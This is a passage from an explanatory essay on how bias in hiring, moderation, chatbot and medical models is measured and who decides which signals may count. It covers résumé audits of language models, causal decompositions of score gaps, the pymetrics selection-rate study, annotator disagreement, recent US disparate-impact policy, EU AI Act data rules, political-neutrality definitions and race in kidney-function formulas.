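This gap could reflect the phrases as much as the names, and a technical lead may well earn more than a people manager. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the résumés and also combined the man's name, title and pronouns with the woman's phrases, and the reverse. The effects of the name line and the phrases then add up to the whole gap. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter, with positive figures favouring men:

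| Model | Name line | Phrases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior role, the phrases raised the estimate in all four models, but the name line had a clear effect only in Llama. The models' written recommendations used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness for the female versions, and this difference depended almost entirely on the phrases.

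GPT-4o mini appears biased towards women in one study and towards men in the other. This is partly because the salary study added phrases, since the name line alone had no clear effect on this model. The direction of bias can also depend on the decision being tested. A man's name line raised DeepSeek's salary estimates, while the DeepSeek model in the 14-model audit preferred to interview women, although the two studies may have used different versions. Gerszberg and colleagues had found the same split between hiring and pay in older models. An employer who tests only one decision can't assume that the result holds for another.

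The racial comparisons in the salary study are harder to interpret. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the groups, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Differences between the Black and White versions may therefore partly reflect whether the applicant's ethnicity was obvious.

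### What a swapped name leaves out

A more basic objection is that the applicants in a paired test don't resemble any real population. Men and women differ on average in years of experience, education and where they live, and assigning names at random breaks these links. This isolates the effect of the name, as intended, but it also means the test can't measure how a model treats the groups as they are.

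In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) created 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, keeping the links between demographic traits and qualifications. They drew each person's gender, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, and estimated years of experience from a long-running study of American households. They chose first names that fit the person's gender and age, and surnames that fit the person's race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, and had language models score it from 0 to 100.

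They divide what gender can influence into qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and state). The total effect of gender then has three parts:

total effect = direct effect + qualification effect + proxy effect

Y(g, Q, P) is the average score of people with gender g, qualifications Q and proxies P. Q and P take the subscript m for the values they would have for a man, and f for the values they would have for a woman.

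- **Total effect:** Y(m, Qₘ, Pₘ) − Y(f, Q_f, P_f). Everything changes.
- **Direct effect:** Y(m, Q_f, P_f) − Y(f, Q_f, P_f). Only gender changes.
- **Qualification effect:** the change in Y when Q_f becomes Qₘ, averaged over the cases where the proxies are a woman's and where they are a man's.
- **Proxy effect:** the change in Y when P_f becomes Pₘ, averaged in the same way over the qualifications.

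The averaging matters because the effects can interact. For example, a model might give more credit for a year of experience under a man's name than under a woman's.

Suppose a model starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 2 points for each year of experience, and adds 4 points for a woman's name. Men in this occupation average 10 years of experience and women average 8. The average man scores 50 + 20 = 70, and the average woman scores 50 + 16 + 4 = 70. The total effect is zero because the qualification effect favours men by 4 points and the proxy effect favours women by 4 points.

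| Comparison | Men | Women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicants | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| One résumé with 9 years of experience, under both names | 68 | 72 | −4 |
| Average applicants with names hidden | 70 | 66 | +4 |

An auditor who compares average scores will find no bias, while one who runs a paired test will find a bias in favor of women. If the employer responds by hiding the names, the model will pass the paired test, but women will score 4 points lower than men on average.

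The fair result depends on whether experience is a legitimate reason to prefer someone. If two more years make people better at the job, the model should count them, and the bonus for a woman's name is the bias. If the extra years make no difference, and women have fewer because they more often take time off to raise children, the penalty for inexperience is unfair to women. The bonus then happens to offset that penalty on average, but it also gives 4 points to women who never took time off.

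The calculation is the same either way. Someone has to decide which path is legitimate, which Yu and colleagues call "ultimately a normative question". For example, they count a person's state of residence as a proxy, but an employer in Ohio may have a good reason to prefer someone who already lives there.

Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In six, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, leaving no detectable total effect. In 53, both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

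They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations whose résumés didn't state the protected attribute, and they conclude that the models inferred it. That is plausible, but a model can react to gender only through something on the page, so this "direct" effect must run through details that the measured variables miss. When a variable had too many categories for stable estimates, the researchers merged some of them. This could easily hide part of what an individual name reveals, in which case some of the direct effect is really a proxy effect.

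The dataset also breaks at least one natural link, the one between first names and race. First names depend only on gender and age, so a name such as Lakisha is no more common among its Black applicants than among its White ones. Yu and colleagues also couldn't check their estimates against the true values, because nobody knows how biased the tested models are. They suggest that future work build a known bias into a model and see whether the method recovers it.

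### A hiring tool in real use

All of these applicants are artificial. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for many employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Pymetrics assesses applicants with online games rather than résumés. The games are meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in the pymetrics database. The label therefore shows whether someone already works there, not how well they do the job. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. Employers typically reject the rest, who make up 41.8% of applicants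 on average.

The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. It compares the share of each group that a process selects:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant counts as adverse impact. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so the system passed. But taken separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, 5.3% against Asian applicants and 0.5% against White applicants.

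Pooling results across jobs hides such gaps when they favour different groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. The model recommends 80 Black and 50 White applicants for the first job, and 30 Black and 60 White applicants for the second. Overall it recommends 110 of 200 from each group, although the impact ratio for the second job is only 0.5. Kline and colleagues similarly found that the average gender gap among human employers was close to zero, although some companies favoured men and others women.

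*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article by the researchers for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against their group. In the paper, these figures are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are higher, at 30.7% and 18.5%.

The study also found that the models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions for all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been 0.418⁴, or about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. One reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant at many companies. Some employers also use the same model.

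Bommasani and colleagues argue that this pattern is distinctive to shared algorithms, because rejections in the 2022 field experiment were close to what independent decisions would produce. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment's fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design. Real applicants differ, and independent recruiters who all recognised a weak applicant would also reject the same person repeatedly. A simulation partly answers this objection. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. This suggests that nobody was unsuitable for every job, but some people may still have been weaker candidates for most of them.

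### What field data can say about cause

The records show what happened to real applicants, which no experiment with invented résumés can do, but they don't show why. Race isn't randomly assigned, so Black and White applicants for a position may also differ in age, country, education or familiarity with such games. The researchers didn't know how well anyone would have done the job, or how well the games predict job performance. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. Race is known for only about 40% of applicants.

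Stanford HAI's article goes further and says that the tools increase racial bias. Showing an increase would require knowing whom the same employers would have selected without the tools, and the data don't include that. The finding of adverse impact doesn't depend on this comparison because it concerns only the rates at which the models recommended people.

The pymetrics models also show that a system can pass one test and fail another. Their inputs contain no name or pronoun, so a paired test that swapped names would find a gap of zero, but the groups' game results still led to different selection rates. Conversely, the model in the worked example selects men and women at equal rates but treats the same résumé differently under a man's name. A paired test can also miss biased training labels, as Isley and colleagues' formula showed.

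| Test | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | The chosen cue changes the decision | Differences that run through experience, colleges or game results |
| Causal paths in representative résumés | How much of a gap runs through each measured path, if the assumed causes are right | Anything the artificial résumés leave out |
| Selection rates in real use | Which groups the system selects less often, and for which jobs | The cause, and biases that cancel within a job |

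A paired test shows whether names affect a model's decisions, but an employer who wants to know who gets rejected needs the selection rates for each job. Neither measures whether the model picks good people, since a lottery that ignored the applications would pass every test in the table, apart from chance differences.

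## Who decides what a model may use

An employer can count how many men and women a model recommends, but someone has to decide whether a difference in experience justifies a difference in the counts. Researchers, subject experts, annotators, companies, legislators and judges make such decisions at different stages, mostly without consulting one another.

### Researchers and subject experts

Developers once wrote code for every input property that a model would use. Bell and Wang point out that this made developers state their assumptions about what was relevant. Neural networks now learn their own features, so developers usually ask which ones are legitimate only after a test exposes a failure.

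A researcher who inspects a model's features can delete a signal before any employer or applicant knows that the model used it. This gives a lot of power to someone who may know little about nursing or recruitment. When Marks and colleagues removed 55 features from their biography classifier, their judgement was easy to accept because hardly anyone thinks gender makes a person a nurse. In disputed cases, the researcher's background is likely to matter more. Bell and Wang suggest that a lab with social scientists is more inclined to ask whether a model reasons as people do. They cite a proposal that parties with differing interests, including developers and users, should define the stress tests. This would make disagreements visible, but someone would still have to decide what to do with a model that passed one party's test and failed another's.

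Subject experts know more about what a task requires. To write their 396 admissions criteria, Isley and colleagues watched officers evaluate applications and joined committee discussions. They expect language models to take over more of this work, but warn that staff might then spend less time discussing which factors should count. Staff need that discussion because there is no consensus on what admissions should reward. An officer may know from experience that applicants who have led organisations do well on the course. But whether the university should prefer them depends on what it thinks its places are for, and the officer has no special expertise in that.

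### The people who label the data

Annotators, whom developers pay to label training examples, have little authority over a project but greatly influence the model. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked a politically and demographically varied group of people to rate social media posts for toxicity and answer questions about their own beliefs. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to give that rating to posts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

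Some of this disagreement comes from missing information. In an earlier experiment, Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its author was probably writing in African American English. Better instructions can reduce that kind of disagreement, but they won't make people with different values agree.

Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which makes the result depend on who votes. Suppose that 80% of the group a comment mocks find it offensive, and 20% of everyone else do. If 10% of annotators belong to the group, the chance that a random annotator calls the comment offensive is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. With five annotators per comment, the results are:

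| Annotators from the mocked group | One annotator says "offensive" | A majority of five says "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 94% |

The vote also hides disagreement among the annotators. If a developer stores only the label "not offensive", people who use the dataset can't tell whether one annotator objected or two.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran instead trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately, so that the spread of its predictions shows how contested an example is. Across seven classification tasks, it predicted the majority's answer as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues extended this approach in *Jury Learning*, where a developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example half women and a third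 Black, and the model predicts how that jury would vote. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

Keeping every label includes keeping the careless ones, and a developer can't assemble a jury without collecting personal details about the annotators. A website must still either remove a comment or leave it up, so jury learning passes the decision from the annotators to whoever picks the jury. This is better than relying on an unexamined majority, because other people can see the choice of jury and object to it.

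### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models for this labelling because a model can apply a written standard to millions of examples. A model can also misapply the standard at that scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only moderately reliable at judging a model's features.

Models often agree with one another more than people do. In 2025, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade answers to political questions and reported that GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time. Human raters doing a similar task agreed with one another 85% of the time. High agreement makes automated grades easy to reproduce, but it is weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on much the same text may share a slant. The grades also depend on a standard that someone had to write.

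### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Legislators and courts can overrule everyone else, but they usually know least about how a particular model works. In US employment cases, courts apply two tests under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer intended. A paired test is used to check for disparate treatment, while selection rates can reveal disparate impact.

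The Supreme Court established disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into the statute, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. The National Law Review describes three steps:

1. The person bringing the claim identifies a particular practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
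3. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose a model rejects applicants with career gaps, and this excludes more women than men. The employer would have to show that such gaps matter for the job. Even then, the employer could still lose if a sample work task would select equally good staff and exclude fewer women.

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The Department of Transportation made the same change, and the Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate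 impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

The most important change for hiring came on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative with less impact. On this reading, the employer in the example would probably need only a plausible reason for disliking career gaps.

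The Justice Department's main argument, set out in the Title VI rule, is that liability for unequal outcomes can lead organisations to treat individuals differently because of their race, which the department says the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. An organisation that is liable for unequal outcomes has to monitor outcomes by race. If it finds a disparity, its safest response may be to adjust its decisions until the disparity disappears. In the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, which announced the June opinion, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses hire on performance.

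Critics reply that Congress has already decided the question for employment. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) accuses the Office of Legal Counsel of ignoring more than fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended when it amended Title VII in 1991. It argues that the new reading would make it easier for employers to exclude capable workers. The critics' reply is much stronger for Title VII than for Title VI, which has no comparable provision and, the Supreme Court has held, prohibits only intentional discrimination.

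The argument about incentives is partly right. Isley and colleagues note that erasing gender from a model's inputs might be illegal balancing, because it pushes admission rates towards equality. But an organisation can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently because of their race. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by training a health-care model to predict illness instead of cost. They still had to look at outcomes by race to discover that the original label was the problem.

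The June opinion didn't change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* says courts, private claimants and state regulators can still apply the old test. A later administration could reverse the policy. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says private plaintiffs have an opening to sue over electronic hiring tools now that the EEOC has stepped back. It also describes one claimant who is suing the agency over its policy of closing disparate-impact complaints.

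Employers now have less official help checking their hiring tools. The EEOC's guidance on adverse impact in hiring algorithms is no longer on its website, National Law Review reports. By October 2026, the agency had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The evidence may also become scarcer. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The agency argued that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law, that collecting it is a burden, and that the requirement may promote discrimination. The reports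 cover employees, not applicants, so they can't show whom a hiring model rejected, but they are one of the few ways outsiders can notice that a company's workforce looks unusual.

### The European Union's rules on data

The European Union is making it easier to use demographic data to look for bias. Its AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text of the Act's data rules, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

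Article 10 has no list of forbidden signals, so discrimination law determines part of what a model may use and the provider judges the rest. But providers must formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the makers of the health-care algorithm would have had to write down that they were using cost to stand for need, and somebody might have questioned it.

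To look for racial bias, a provider generally needs to know people's race, which EU privacy law treats as a special category of data, along with health and political opinions. Sex and age are not special categories, so a check for gender bias faces fewer obstacles. The AI Act's original exception for bias checks was in Article 10(5). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, replaced it with a new Article 4a, which allows the use of special-category data where strictly necessary, on these conditions:

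- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects people's identities, for example with pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
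- The provider records why it needed the data.

The older exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, on the reasoning that they can cause discrimination too. It doesn't require these added organisations to look for bias. Europe's data-protection authorities had asked in January for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

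These safeguards protect people whose ethnicity or health could be used against them, but they also make some checks harder. A company that can't share the data will struggle to give independent auditors what they need, and one that deletes the data after correcting a bias may not notice if the bias returns.

The permission in Article 4a already applies, but the duties in Article 10 do not yet. They were due to take effect for hiring systems in August 2026, and the new regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The EU's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer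 could therefore keep using an old hiring model for years without its provider having to meet Article 10.

### Political neutrality

Most people agree that a hiring model shouldn't prefer one race, but they agree much less about what would make a chatbot politically unbiased. The US government and AI companies have each offered definitions.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless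 the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results.

The order's defenders can point to real failures, such as an image generator, cited in the order, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. The order also covers only what the government buys, and any customer may decide what it wants from a product.

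Critics object that an order against ideology singles out one side's ideas. Its description of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the order would discourage companies from correcting real biases in their models. Companies often sell nearly the same model to everyone, so a condition on federal purchases could affect private users too.

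OpenAI published its own definition in October 2025. It counts five kinds of behaviour as political bias:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- stressing one side where several perspectives are legitimate
- escalating the user's political language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- declining political questions without good reason

OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias.

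Under Anthropic's definition, published the following month, a model is even-handed if it answers matching requests from opposing political positions with similar depth, quality and willingness. To test this, Anthropic's researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an argument supporting the Democratic approach to health care and one for an argument supporting the Republican approach. They measured refusals separately, because a model that refuses both requests also treats them equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%.

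The two companies' figures for GPT-5 don't contradict each other, because most ordinary conversations aren't about politics, whereas every question in Anthropic's test was. The difference shows how much a claim of neutrality depends on how neutrality is defined and which questions are asked. Both companies also graded their own products, using language models as judges. Anthropic published its questions and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher than its own models, which makes simple favouritism less likely.

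Neither definition settles what to do when the evidence favours one side. If one party's claim about crime is accurate and the other's is false, equally persuasive essays would be even-handed but leave some readers misinformed. The executive order has the same difficulty, since it calls for both truth and neutrality but has no rule for cases where people dispute which claims are true. OpenAI's definition depends on a judgement about which perspectives are legitimate. A company has to make that judgement, and publishing it at least lets outsiders disagree with something specific.

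### Four answers to the question of authority

The main positions on who should decide each combine a claim about the facts with a principle about authority:

| Leave the decision to | Factual premise | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | They know best which signals predict the outcome, and why | Whoever understands a question best should settle it |
| Affected people | They notice harms that others overlook | People should have a say in rules whose errors they bear |
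| The law | Reasonable people will continue to disagree about which signals are fair | A rule that binds everyone should come from a process that everyone can challenge |
| Each deployer | The right signals depend on a purpose and a population that the deployer knows best | Whoever answers for a decision should control how it is made |

The factual premises are all plausible, so the dispute is mostly about how far each principle extends. Knowing which signals predict an outcome doesn't qualify someone to say which errors are worse. Affected people can have opposing interests, and Sap's annotators differed by belief as well as by identity, so one member of a group can't speak for all of it. Laws change slowly, but an election can change how they are enforced. A deployer knows what the model is for but may suffer little harm when it is wrong about someone.

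### Race in an estimate of kidney function

Medicine is a hard case because a patient's race can help predict their risk. The best-documented example is a formula much simpler than a neural network.

Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is laborious, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In the studies behind the older formulas, Black participants had more creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function. A formula introduced in 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, patients can generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but if the patient was Black, the formula raised the estimate to 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, and the patient had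 to wait.

In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues compared several formulas with direct measurements. These are the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A positive figure means the formula made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009 formula, without the multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
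| New formula, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The old formula for estimating kidney function erred in a direction that delayed transplants for Black patients. Simply deleting race reversed the error for Black patients and made it larger. The new formula's errors are closer in size across the two groups, but it underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in everyone else.

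Experts could produce this table, but they can't choose a row from the table alone. An estimate that is too low helps a patient join the transplant list earlier, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a cancer drug, because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body. Experts had also accepted racial multipliers for about two decades, and their agreement did not make the practice right.

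Asking the people affected adds information missing from the table, such as how much a year on dialysis matters. But a Black patient waiting for a kidney and a Black patient starting chemotherapy may want different formulas. The choice also affects other patients on the transplant list, because there are too few kidneys.

The legal tests weigh against the multiplier because it treats patients differently by race. The new formula treats everyone alike, but its errors are unequal. A regulator who looks only for intentional discrimination would object to the multiplier and might never examine the new formula. A disparate impact test would at least prompt someone to ask about the formula's errors.

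Individual hospitals acted first. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston stopped using the multiplier in 2017, four years before a task force of kidney specialists recommended the new formula nationwide. But while each hospital chose its own formula, the same blood test result could put a patient on the transplant list in one city and not in another. Hospitals needed a common rule because the list allocates organs across them. The national transplant network banned the race-based calculation in 2022, and in 2023 it told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost.

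This sequence worked fairly well because someone could measure the right answer. Direct measurements turned an argument about race into a choice between errors of known size, and patients and doctors could then discuss which errors mattered most. Inker and colleagues also made the choice easier by adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to the formula without race, which made the formula more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups. Employers and universities rarely have anything like a direct measurement of merit, so they can't narrow their disagreements this way.

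Removing race from the kidney formula ended a harmful adjustment, but it doesn't justify removing race from every medical model. In 2024 Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson studied predictions of colorectal cancer. Family history of the disease was less informative for Black patients, probably because their records of it were less complete. A model that included race could allow for this. It predicted cancer better and placed more Black patients in the high-risk group that might get screening.
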